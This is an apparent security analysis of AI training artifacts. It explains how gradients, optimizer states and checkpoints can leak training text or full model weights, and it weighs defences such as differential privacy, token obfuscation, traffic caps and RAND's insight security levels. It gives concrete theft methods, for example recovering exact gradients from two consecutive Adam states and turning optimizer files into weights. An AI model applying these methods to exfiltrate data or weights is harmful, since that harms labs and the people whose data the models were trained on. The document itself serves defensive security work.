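It is unclear how much text a thief could recover from these records. The compressed record has over 900,000 bits, more than enough to hold a 512-token passage, which needs about 8,700. Some earlier methods keep a projected gradient table for each layer. In principle, DAGER's test should still work on such a table if the example has fewer tokens than the table has rows or columns and the thief has the projection matrices. LoRIF can reduce each table to its strongest component, which leaves the thief with one blended vector instead of a space to test against. Compression chosen to save storage may therefore also protect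 the text, but Kalikman and colleagues list compression among the defences they did not test.

An index of stored gradients may be easier to exploit than the gradients themselves. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes software that writes gradients to disk during training and indexes each one by a hash of the example's input, a short code computed from its content. Unless the hash uses a secret key, anyone who can read the index and guess an example exactly can compute its hash and find out whether the lab trained on it, and at which step.

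Engineers may also dump gradients to disk while they look for a numerical fault. Labs publish very little about this, so outsiders can only guess how many such files exist and how long they survive. A dump from a single accelerator group is more dangerous than one taken after the gradients are summed across groups. Crash-recovery systems that copy or store gradients at every step also reveal little text if they save the summed gradient.

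Fine-tuning for a customer removes much of the protection that large batches provide, because its batches are small. Eight confidential records of 500 tokens total 4,000 tokens, well below a layer width of 16,384, so even the gradient summed over the whole batch has low rank. These jobs deserve the strictest rules on storing gradients, though they are small compared with pretraining.

### Links between sites and what an insider gains

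A lab that trains a model across several sites has to send gradients between them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the gradient of a model with 32 billion weights at 128 GB in 32-bit numbers, so four trainers exchange hundreds of gigabytes in each round. With an alternative method, DiLoCo, each site trains alone for several steps and then sends its total change in weights, called a pseudo-gradient. In the paper's tests of DiLoCo with a 7-billion-weight model, each site sent 30.5 GB every eight steps. A sparser version cut this to 1.77 GB by holding back small changes until they had added up to enough to affect the model's 16-bit weights.

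A pseudo-gradient mixes the text of several training steps, and an optimizer such as Adam has already rescaled it. That should make the text harder to recover, but mixing steps does not always prevent recovery. Li and Li also tried SOMP on updates from clients that had trained for several steps, and it still recovered substantial information. A pseudo-gradient puts the model itself at more risk than a gradient does, because anyone who knows the weights at the start of a round can subtract the full pseudo-gradient to get the site's new weights exactly.

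A gradient seldom adds much to what an intruder inside a data centre can already read, because the accelerator that holds it also holds weights and training tokens. A batch of 67 million tokens takes about 270 megabytes when stored as token IDs, so copying the text is far easier than reconstructing it from terabytes of gradient. Someone tapping the network may also see the weights, because some training runs use fully sharded data parallelism, in which each device stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest over the network as needed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-software company Cursor, describes training this way.

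Gradients matter most to people without access to the training data. A researcher may have permission to query an attribution index but not to read the corpus behind it, and a support engineer may receive a debugging dump from a customer's job. Stored gradients should therefore have the same access rules as the text they came from.

### Rebuilding the model from its updates

Gradients can also reveal the model. The final weights $w_T$ are the starting weights plus every change that the optimizer made:

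$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

Each update $u_t$ depends on the gradient, the optimizer state and settings such as the learning rate. A thief with the starting weights, every summed gradient and the settings can rerun the optimizer without training data. In pretraining the starting weights are random, and the thief can regenerate them from the code and the random seed. Small rounding errors should do little harm, because the recorded gradients stay the same even if the thief's weights drift slightly.

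Replaying the run would take little compute. At about 12 operations per weight per step, 230,000 Adam steps on a trillion weights take roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, pretraining Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or about a million times as many.

Recording gradients is a bad way to steal a model because the record is so large. At 2 to 4 TB per gradient, the gradients from a full run take up 460 to 920 petabytes, while the final weights take up 2 TB. A thief who can copy that much data can copy a checkpoint instead. Even a thief who starts from a stolen checkpoint and records only the later gradients gains nothing if every update is as large as the model.

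Post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports that long stretches of pretraining moved the weights of released models by over a third of their norm (the length of the full weight vector). Supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15%, and reinforcement learning by about 0.1%. Small changes can still matter a great deal. Relative to its size, a reinforcement learning update altered the models' outputs hundreds of times more than a random change did.

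### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time attempting tasks, often on separate inference servers that may be in another city. After each training step, those servers need the new weights. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending a full trillion-weight model between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a 2025 run by the company Prime Intellect in which sending 62 GB took 14 minutes on average.

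Most of that traffic is unnecessary because of rounding. The servers use BF16, which can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, Adam changes a weight by about 0.000003 per step. If the weight starts midway between two rounding boundaries, it must move in the same direction for about 20 steps before its 16-bit copy changes, even though the 32-bit master copy changes at every step.

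In models of up to 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 99% of the master weights in a model of 30 billion weights changed per step, compared with 0.6 to 0.7% of the BF16 weights, in each of five training setups. At least 98% of the BF16 weights also stayed the same in models of up to 671 billion weights. Jiang and colleagues found change rates of 0.6 to 1.2% in the first five steps of six models, and about 2% in later steps of two.

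A trainer can therefore send only the weights that changed, and the servers can rebuild the new model exactly.

| Source | Weights in the model | Full copy | Update per step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 0.108 GB | Live runs over the public internet |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 247 GB | 5.9 GB | Test with 3% of weights changed |
| Hu and colleagues | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | About 31 GB | Projection, before compression |
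| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1.04 trillion | About 2,080 GB in BF16 | "A handful of gigabytes" | Production run |

Cursor's updates are surprisingly small for such a large model. This may be partly because Cursor used a 4-bit format for much of the forward pass, and coarser formats hide more changes. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, an 8-bit format reduced the share of changed weights to 0.07%.

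At 5 GB per step, a complete chain of 1,000 updates still takes up 5 TB, more than twice the size of the finished trillion-weight model in BF16. But each update is small enough to leave a data centre unnoticed. The chain is also useless without the weights it starts from, because each update fits only the version before it. If a lab starts from a public model, a thief can download those weights. Cursor built Composer 2 on the openly available Kimi K2.5 but continued pretraining it before reinforcement learning, so a thief would also need the weights produced by that extra pretraining.

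A thief who wants only the end result can take a single difference between the starting and final weights. This difference is less sparse than one step's update, because more weights cross a rounding boundary over many steps. Shiromani examined three released models that their developers had post-trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. That stage left 67 to 79% of the stored BF16 weights unchanged. For a frontier model, the difference would still be large, but considerably smaller than a full copy.

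Cursor uploads its updates to a shared storage bucket, and inference clusters in the US and Europe download them and rebuild the weights independently. Anyone who can read the bucket and has the starting weights can do the same. The clusters are probably a greater risk, since each one holds the complete model. Sparse updates make it practical to run more clusters in more places, including on another company's machines, as Cursor did with its partner Fireworks AI.

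Small updates could also help a lab prevent theft of its weights. If each update takes 5 GB, the lab can cap outgoing traffic at about that amount per step, and a thief limited to the same link would need about 400 steps to send 2 TB. Jiang and colleagues cite a Kimi K2 run whose figures imply steps of nearly four hours, so the theft would take about two months at that rate. A draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level, also proposes limits on traffic between sites. The cap doesn't work if the same link has to carry full copies of the model to new or restarted servers. In NeMo-DCR, such a server can instead copy the model from a neighbour that already has it.

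### Defences and their costs

Differential privacy is the only common defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one example barely changes the probability of any result. For a training procedure $M$, two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example, and any set of results $S$:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes each step as follows:

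1. The program computes a separate gradient for every example.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length. With a limit of 1, the gradient $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. The optimizer uses the noisy result, and the program keeps account of how much privacy the run has used up so far.

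Separate gradients take extra computation or memory, and the noise slows learning. If each entry gets noise of about 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000 for a model with a million weights and about a million for a model with a trillion. Large batches help because the signal grows with the number of examples while the noise stays the same. Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, also helps. Both make the method easier to justify for fine-tuning on medical records than for pretraining a frontier model.

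Moderate noise can weaken attacks with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't provide the formal guarantee of differential privacy. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on a question-answering task, accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded a standard deviation of 0.01. Noise of 0.001 spoiled most of TIGER's results on eight sequences, but the attack still scored 71 on a single sequence. Neither they nor Li and Li tested the full method with clipping and privacy accounting. If a lab adds noise only after summing gradients across accelerator groups, the noise protects people in the training data from those who later obtain the model, but not from someone who reads one group's gradients.

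Secure aggregation hides individual gradients from the server that adds them up. Each pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. The masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total. The participants have to exchange keys and recover when one drops out. That may be worth the effort for hospitals that do not trust a central server, but a lab that runs every machine itself gets most of the benefit from encrypting the links between them. Secure aggregation leaves the total exposed, so it does little against attacks that work on sums, such as SOMP or the repeated subtraction by Shrikanth and colleagues.

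Token obfuscation changes the training text instead of the gradient. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called GHOST, developed by five researchers who all also worked on the GRAB attack. For each token, GHOST looks for substitutes that have a similar vector but a different meaning, and rejects other forms of the same word. It then picks the combination that best reproduces the model's internal activity on the original sentence. The client fine-tunes on the altered text, so even a perfect inversion recovers that text instead of the original.

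In tests on 21 models, the strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and Feng and colleagues report that GHOST also resisted attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Models fine-tuned with GHOST performed about as well as models trained on the original text. Before training starts, GHOST has to search for substitutes for every sentence, running the model repeatedly to compare candidates. It also needs a model that has already learned which tokens are similar, so it suits fine-tuning on confidential records but cannot protect a pretraining run that starts from random weights.

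## Optimizer states and the other files saved for restarting a run

Training software normally discards each gradient after one step, but the optimizer keeps a trace of it in its running averages. Every resumable checkpoint saves those averages to disk, along with smaller files that record the settings and the run's progress. A saved average usually reveals less training text than a fresh gradient, but the file that holds it often also contains a full copy of the weights, and the smaller files show how the lab trains its models.

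### What Adam remembers

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the optimizer by three formulas, which the program applies separately to every weight at each step $t$:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient for the weight $w$, $m$ is a running average of gradients, and $v$ is a running average of squared gradients. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. The program corrects this by dividing $m$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, and the hats mark the corrected values.

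The checkpoint stores Adam's running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of the squared gradient, $v$. What they reveal about past gradients depends on $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages. At the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the latest gradient has 10% of the weight in $m$, the one before it has 9%, and the last ten together have 65%. At Kingma and Ba's default $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the last 1,000 steps have 63% of the weight in $v$. Language-model runs often use a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, at which the last 20 steps or so have that same share.

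With batches as large as Kimi K2's, ten steps cover 670 million tokens, so recovering text from $m$ is even harder than recovering it from a single gradient. The average of squared gradients is harder still to use, because squaring removes the sign of every entry and mostly destroys the low-rank structure that DAGER relies on.

Small fine-tuning jobs are more exposed. If a hospital trains on one 100-token record at a time, the last 100 steps cover 10,000 tokens, which is fewer than the number of dimensions in a layer of width 16,384. Steps older than that make up less than 0.003% of $m$. In principle, an attack that tolerates a little noise could test tokens against $m$ much as it would against a gradient, and find words from dozens of recent records at once.

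The embedding table is also a weak point. If a token never occurred in the job, the entries in its row of $v$ are exactly zero. With the default settings, the entries for a token that did occur take tens of thousands of steps to fade to zero. A thief with the tokenizer can therefore identify nearly every distinct token in the fine-tuning data, including pieces of rare names and codes, without the weights. This works only if the job trains the embedding table, starts with a fresh optimizer state, and uses a model with separate tables for input and output.

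### Recovering a gradient from two saved states

A thief who has the states from two consecutive steps can calculate the exact gradient between them. Rearranging the formula for $m$ gives

$$g_t = \frac{m_t - \beta_1 m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1}$$

Suppose $m$ for three weights is $(0.4, 0.2, -1.0)$ after one step and $(0.46, 0.13, -0.75)$ after the next. The thief multiplies the older values by 0.9, which gives $(0.36, 0.18, -0.9)$, and subtracts them from the newer ones to get $(0.10, -0.05, 0.15)$. Dividing by 0.1 gives the gradient, $(1.0, -0.5, 1.5)$. This is the top row of the gradient from the earlier one-example calculation, and the thief can divide it by 0.5 to recover the input.

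The calculation requires $\beta_1$, but PyTorch, the library many training frameworks are built on, saves it in the same file as the averages. A thief who has to guess $\beta_1$ can check the guess against $v$, because the same subtraction applied to $v$ must give the square of each recovered entry.

If the states are several steps apart, the subtraction gives a blend of all the gradients in between. At 22 seconds per step, checkpoints saved every 30 minutes are about 80 steps apart. By then the older average's contribution to the newer one has shrunk to 0.02% of its original size, so subtracting it changes little. An ordinary archive of checkpoints therefore doesn't expose single gradients, but saving the full state at every step, as a lab might to avoid losing work, would expose all of them.

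A thief with one full checkpoint and the 32-bit weights from the following step may be able to recover the gradient used in that step. The change in the weights shows how far Adam moved each one, and the checkpoint contains the old averages and the learning rate. The new gradient is then the only unknown in Adam's formulas, and the thief can usually solve for it, apart from rounding errors. Without the optimizer state, an outsider normally can't work out the gradient from two sets of weights, because Adam rescales it.

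Storing the averages in 16 bits, as Applied Compute does, makes the recovered gradient less accurate. BF16 can round $m$ by up to 0.4%, and dividing by 0.1 makes that error ten times as large. The larger error would probably push true tokens over DAGER's threshold, though TIGER might still find some of them.

Muon has the same weakness. Before each update, it reshapes a copy of its single running average so that no one direction dominates. The file stores the original average, so two consecutive states are again enough to recover the gradient. NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.layer_wise_optimizer*, a manual page for its training library Megatron Core, reserves Muon for two-dimensional weights. Most teams that use Muon train the remaining weights, usually including the embedding table, with Adam. Their files therefore hold one average for most weights and two for the rest, and the embedding rows can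 still reveal the list of tokens.

### An optimizer file can contain the whole model

Training software often saves the 32-bit master weights together with the optimizer's averages. *Model Checkpointing*, a manual page for Microsoft's widely used training library DeepSpeed, states that each process in a run has to save its master weights along with its optimizer and scheduler states. The library also includes a routine that extracts the 32-bit weights from the saved optimizer states and merges them into one file. According to DeepSpeed, users can then train with that file without the library or share it on a model hub.

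The conversion script, *zero to fp32*, loads each optimizer file and immediately discards the two averages because, according to a comment in the code, it needs only the master weights. A thief who has copied only files labelled "optimizer" can use this script to turn them into a complete set of weights.

Megatron Core works in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* explains that optimizer steps always use 32-bit main weights, and NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.distrib optimizer* describes a separate checkpoint file for these weights and both averages. With 16-bit working weights and 32-bit gradients, each accelerator needs

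$$6 + \frac{12}{d}$$

bytes per weight, where $d$ is the number of data-parallel copies of the model. The 12 bytes are the master weight and the two averages, which the library divides among the copies. For a trillion weights and 256 copies, each share is about 47 GB, and a third of it is weights.

One share is of little use because it contains only 1/256 of the model. A thief who collects all 256 does not need a cluster like the lab's, because Megatron Core can load a checkpoint under a different parallel layout from the one used to save it, as NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* describes.

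This makes file names a poor basis for security rules. A lab that deletes an old model file but keeps the optimizer file for research has usually kept the model. But not every optimizer file contains weights. Forgather's *Optimizers*, from a small open-source project, describes a version of Adam that keeps everything in 16 bits and has no master copy of the weights. It rounds each number up or down at random, with probability proportional to how close the number is to each neighbour, so that tiny changes add up correctly on average. Security staff therefore have to find out what each training setup writes to disk.

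### Restarting without the averages

A thief who has the weights but not the optimizer's averages can still continue training. The code-comparison site SemanticDiff shows a DeepSpeed fix for resuming from a checkpoint with a newly initialised optimizer.

The first steps are rougher than usual. When both averages start from zero, the corrected $m$ equals the latest gradient and the square root of the corrected $v$ equals its size. Every weight then moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In an ongoing run, the noise from successive batches partly cancels out in $m$. If the gradients were pure noise, a typical step would be only

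$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} \approx 0.23$$

of the learning rate, so the first step after a restart would be about four times as long. The usual remedy is to begin with a low learning rate and raise it while the averages fill up. Even at a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, this would take about 1,000 steps, or 67 billion tokens at Kimi K2's batch size, which is 0.4% of its pretraining data. At 0.95 it would take far fewer.

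It is hard to find published measurements of how much continued training suffers without the original optimizer states, and there seem to be none for a model of frontier size. Common practice suggests that the effect is tolerable. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) note in *Fishers for Free?* that developers do not usually share optimizer states, so teams that continue training a public model normally do without them. Cursor presumably did so when it continued pretraining Kimi K2.5. A lab needs the averages stored in the optimizer states to resume a run exactly where it stopped, but a thief has no reason to do that.

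### Estimating which weights matter

The squared average also indicates which weights have the most influence on the model's output, meaning that a small change to them would alter the predictions a lot. Statisticians measure this influence with the Fisher information. They usually estimate it for each weight by adding up the squared gradient over individual examples. Kingma and Ba described $v$ as an approximation of the Fisher information but did not test this.

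Li and colleagues took $v$ from training runs and used it in place of a separately computed Fisher estimate in six settings. It performed about as well overall, and it always beat a simple method that uses no Fisher information. In one test, they removed the three quarters of an image classifier's weights ranked least important. Ranking the weights by $v$ worked slightly worse than ranking them by the Fisher estimate and much better than removing weights at random. Computing the Fisher estimate took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours across the settings, while loading $v$ took less than a second.

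A thief could use these scores to shrink a stolen model, merge it with another, or train it on new tasks while protecting its existing skills. But $v$ saves little computation, because anyone who has the weights and suitable text can compute a Fisher estimate with about as much compute as training on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. $v$ may also be less accurate for large language models. When Li and colleagues lowered $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.95, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.8% in a test where a small network learned ten sets of images one after another.

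In one of the six settings, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 22 datasets and treated each run's $v$ as a fingerprint of the task. These fingerprints were more accurate than the Fisher estimate at predicting which dataset would best prepare the model for another. A stolen optimizer state may therefore reveal roughly what kind of material a customer trained on, even if the thief cannot recover a single sentence.

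### Evidence on training data

Researchers have hardly studied what optimizer states reveal about individual training examples. No published study appears to have tried to recover training data from a saved Adam or Muon state, and the closest experiments use trained weights instead.

In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani and Refael (2026) trained models on handwritten digits and small photographs using plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon, and tried to reconstruct the training images from the weights. Models trained with Muon sometimes yielded better reconstructions than those trained with plain gradient descent, depending on the architecture and training setup. Models trained with Adam consistently resisted the attacks better. Habani and Refael attribute this to the fact that the part of the solution specific to Adam records only which weights reached the maximum size and with which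 sign. This is a guess, but a stolen optimizer state might weaken this protection, because Adam's saved averages contain the sizes of recent gradients.

Using an optimizer that stores information about past gradients does not by itself prevent an attacker from recovering training data. *Deep Leakage from Model in Federated Learning* (2022) describes an attack that reconstructs images from successive sets of weights. The attack worked equally well against plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which keeps a running record of past gradients.

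The squared average $v$ might also help with membership inference, which is deciding whether a given example was in the training data. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that the best possible attack on models trained with stochastic gradient descent needs the weights as well as the model's outputs. The paper's attack relies on the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of compute to calculate for a large model. Since $v$ is a rough estimate of curvature that the thief already has, it could reduce the compute such attacks need.

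The signal from any one example would be much stronger in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Each record in the newest batch supplies about 1.25% of $m$ when fine-tuning uses batches of eight, compared with about 0.001% for each document in a pretraining batch of 8,192.

### Data position, random seeds and schedules

A checkpoint also records where the run stopped. According to the source code of Renate, an open-source library for retraining models, a DeepSpeed checkpoint should contain, besides the weights, the optimizer, the learning-rate scheduler, the number of steps taken and skipped, and the sizes of the groups of accelerators that split the data and the model. A rival could use the group sizes to estimate roughly how many accelerators the lab used. Skipped steps often mean that numbers overflowed, so a high count suggests an unstable run.

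When a run restarts, the data loader, which feeds examples to the model, has to continue from where it stopped, or the run would repeat some examples and miss others. NVIDIA describes a loader in Megatron Core that blends several datasets the same way after a restart. To do that, the software needs the position in each dataset and the proportions of the blend. The position is useless to someone who does not have the data, but the proportions show how much code, mathematics or other material the lab decided to use. A thief who also has the data can work out which examples went into each step, and could pair them with the gradients recovered from consecutive states.

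The saved state of the random number generator can weaken protections against gradient inversion, including dropout, which randomly turns off parts of the network during training. The GRAB attack has to estimate which parts were off, but a thief with the saved state and the training code can regenerate the pattern for the training steps after the save.

Theft of a saved random number generator state is more serious when training uses differential privacy, because the privacy guarantee depends on noise that no attacker can reproduce. If the program draws this noise from an ordinary generator and saves the generator's state, a thief can recreate the noise for later steps and subtract it. A lab can avoid this by using a cryptographic generator and giving it a new secret seed after every restart.

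### Logs, trial runs and RAND's insight levels

Before a large run, a lab usually trains many smaller models to compare settings. Each leaves a configuration file and a log of its loss, and often a few checkpoints. These records show how the loss falls as the model and the data grow, which changes helped and which failed. Trial runs can also cost far more than the final run's cost suggests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of an earlier model, V3, cost $5.6 million in computing, excluding prior research and experiments.

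That example comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report of July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report defines algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights and raw data. Its examples include optimizers, ways of selecting data, and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. The report also recognises the value of knowing what does not work, which a lab's abandoned experiments record better than its successful run does.

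A thief can use a stolen model immediately, and can use a stolen training recipe to improve every later model they build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But to use a recipe, a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them.

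They list training checkpoints, experimental branches (side versions of the code) and abandoned repositories among the places where less secure copies may survive, all of which might contain sensitive implementations. They note that less secure copies played a part in breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and London's Heathrow Airport, but they do not cite a case involving a checkpoint. Even without a settings file, the shapes of a checkpoint's weight tables reveal much of the architecture, and the optimizer's entries show which algorithm the lab used. If the lab had invented a new optimizer, its unfamiliar entries would be visible in every saved state.

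RAND had previously defined security levels for weights. The new report adds five insight security levels (ISLs), based on a literature review and the views of 20 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and builds on the corresponding protection for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Test models kept off the public internet, intrusion detection |
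| ISL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted devices, need-to-know sharing within teams |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Sensitivity labels, separate compartments with access lists, no removable drives |
| ISL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, copies that expire, two-person access |
| ISL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, separate suppliers |

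The report illustrates the levels with an imaginary data researcher who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the team that owns the recipe sends only a summary, and at ISL3, that summary passes through a logged channel that raises an alert the first time anyone uses it. At ISL5, the researcher does not know who works on the recipe.

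Settings files need this kind of control because they are too small for a limit on outgoing traffic to stop them. For ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest planting slightly altered recipes or settings, so that a leaked copy reveals who had it. A lab would have to keep the altered versions away from the files its training software reads, or they would spoil its own runs.

Under this scheme, a lab could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. This split is hard to apply to a resumable checkpoint, which contains both. One of the ISL3 measures could help. Under it, software assembles the sensitive parts only when a job needs them, then removes or locks the assembled copy. A lab could store its settings, data mixture and logs apart from the weights, under separate permissions, and let the restart program combine what it needs. An engineer studying a loss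 spike could then read the log without getting access to the weights.

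## What a stolen intermediate checkpoint is worth

A checkpoint from the middle of a training run holds an unfinished model. A thief can finish training it without the optimizer's averages, but needs computing power, data and time. Meanwhile, other developers publish better models that anyone can download. The checkpoint's value depends on how much of the finished model's ability it already has and how long free models take to match that ability.

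### How ability grows during a run

Researchers fit scaling laws to the results of many runs. A common form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that come from the fit. Within one run $N$ stays the same, so only the last term shrinks. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 put $\beta$ at about 0.28, at which doubling the tokens cuts that term by 18%. A later reanalysis put it at 0.37.

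Each further cut of this size takes twice as much data, so most of the improvement comes early. At a $\beta$ of 0.28, 92% of the drop in loss between the 1% mark and the end of a run happens by the halfway point, and 98% by the 80% mark. The higher estimate of $\beta$ makes both shares slightly larger.

The formula is a simplification, but the general shape of the curve seems to hold across model sizes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes six open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The team trained four of them, with roughly 4 to 36 billion weights, on the same 22 trillion tokens. When the team divided each model's loss by that model's final loss, the four curves nearly coincided.

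Benchmark scores rise less predictably than the loss falls. *How2Everything* (2026) gives scores for checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model series from the Allen Institute for AI, on a test of how-to instructions. These are the results for the version with 7 billion weights:

| Share of pretraining done | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.09 | 2.61 | 4.74 | 7.10 | 7.66 | 8.39 | 8.84 | 10.43 |

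After 20% of the run, the model had reached two thirds of its final pretraining score. After 80%, its score was still 15% below the final one, although the formula implies that at least 98% of the total drop in loss had occurred by then.

Models gain some skills only after pretraining. Many labs now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model keeps learning to predict text, but from more carefully chosen data and much longer documents. During this stage, the smallest OLMo 2 model's score on the how-to test rose from 1.59 to 6.39. In *ArchSpace* (2026), mid-training raised the score of a model built to the OLMo 3 design from 2.7 to 36.1 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long documents.

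The same is true of work as an agent. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of their own 30-billion-weight model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 10% of the bugs at the end of its second training stage, 27% at the end of the third, which was the first to include longer documents and records of agents at work, and 31% after two more stages. A thief who takes a checkpoint from pretraining therefore gets most of the model's general knowledge but much less of its skill with long documents and multi-step tasks.

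A thief who copies the newest checkpoint may also end up with a damaged model. The 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model lost about 28 points on one knowledge test at a single checkpoint early in mid-training, with no matching jump in the loss, and had recovered by the next checkpoint. With the largest model, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pretraining and abandoned the steps in between, including one stretch where the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4.

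### The cost of finishing the run

The largest K2-Horizon model is a good worked example because the team published its token counts. It has 375 billion weights and uses about 23.6 billion of them for each token. Pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-training another 1.9 trillion. At six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

If a thief rents GPUs at $2 an hour and each performs 350 trillion useful operations per second, about a third of the peak speed of the H200 chips the team used, all of pretraining would cost $3.4 million. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5, using an estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative, and the calculation treats all of those operations as pretraining.

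| Checkpoint taken at | Drop in loss already made | Pretraining tokens left | Cost of the rest | Cost for a GPT-5-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 7.6 trillion | $1.7 million | $52 million |
| 80% | 98% | 3.0 trillion | $0.7 million | $21 million |
| 95% | 99% | 0.8 trillion | $0.2 million | $5 million |

To match the final base model, the thief also has to pay for mid-training, which adds $0.4 million at K2-Horizon's scale and about $13 million at the larger scale. For a thief with a 95% checkpoint, mid-training costs more than twice as much as finishing pretraining. A thief in a hurry could skip the rest of pretraining and start mid-training immediately. With an 80% checkpoint, this would give up only the last 2% of the drop in loss, though perhaps more on some benchmarks.

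These sums are small for a state or a large company. Getting enough chips may be harder than getting the money. Finishing K2-Horizon's pretraining from the 80% mark would take 1,000 GPUs two weeks, and the GPT-5-sized run would take 10,000 GPUs six weeks.

The thief would also have to use different data unless the lab's data came with the checkpoint. The K2 team continued training its own model under very similar conditions. After 47% of pretraining, it discarded the optimizer state, switched to a new data mixture and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps, or 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. The finished base model was competitive with leading open models of its class. The team also published its pretraining data, which a thief could use.

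### Lowering the learning rate and averaging checkpoints

A high learning rate helps a model learn quickly but makes the weights bounce around a good solution without settling into it. Labs therefore lower the rate before the end of training. Many now keep it constant for most of the run and lower it only in the last part, so a checkpoint from the constant phase performs worse than it would after a little more training with a falling rate.

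*IMU-1* (2026) measured the effect in a small model. With a constant learning rate, the loss ended at 3.188. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of the run brought the loss to 3.125, the same as when the rate fell throughout the run. Lowering it over only the last 10% gave 3.234, which is worse than not lowering it at all, so a thief might need a few attempts to get this right. Checkpoints from the constant phase are convenient to steal because, as *IMU-1* notes, a developer can continue training them on more data before lowering the rate.

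Averaging several checkpoints can achieve much the same without any training. Take four successive checkpoints, the first with weights $w_0$, and call the changes between them $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. Their average is

$$\bar{w} = w_0 + \tfrac{3}{4}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}u_3$$

Averaging checkpoints shrinks later weight changes more than earlier ones, much as if the learning rate had fallen over that stretch of training. The match is approximate because a lower rate would have led the model to different weights and therefore different gradients. *WSM* (2025) proposes a training schedule that replaces the falling rate with averaging.

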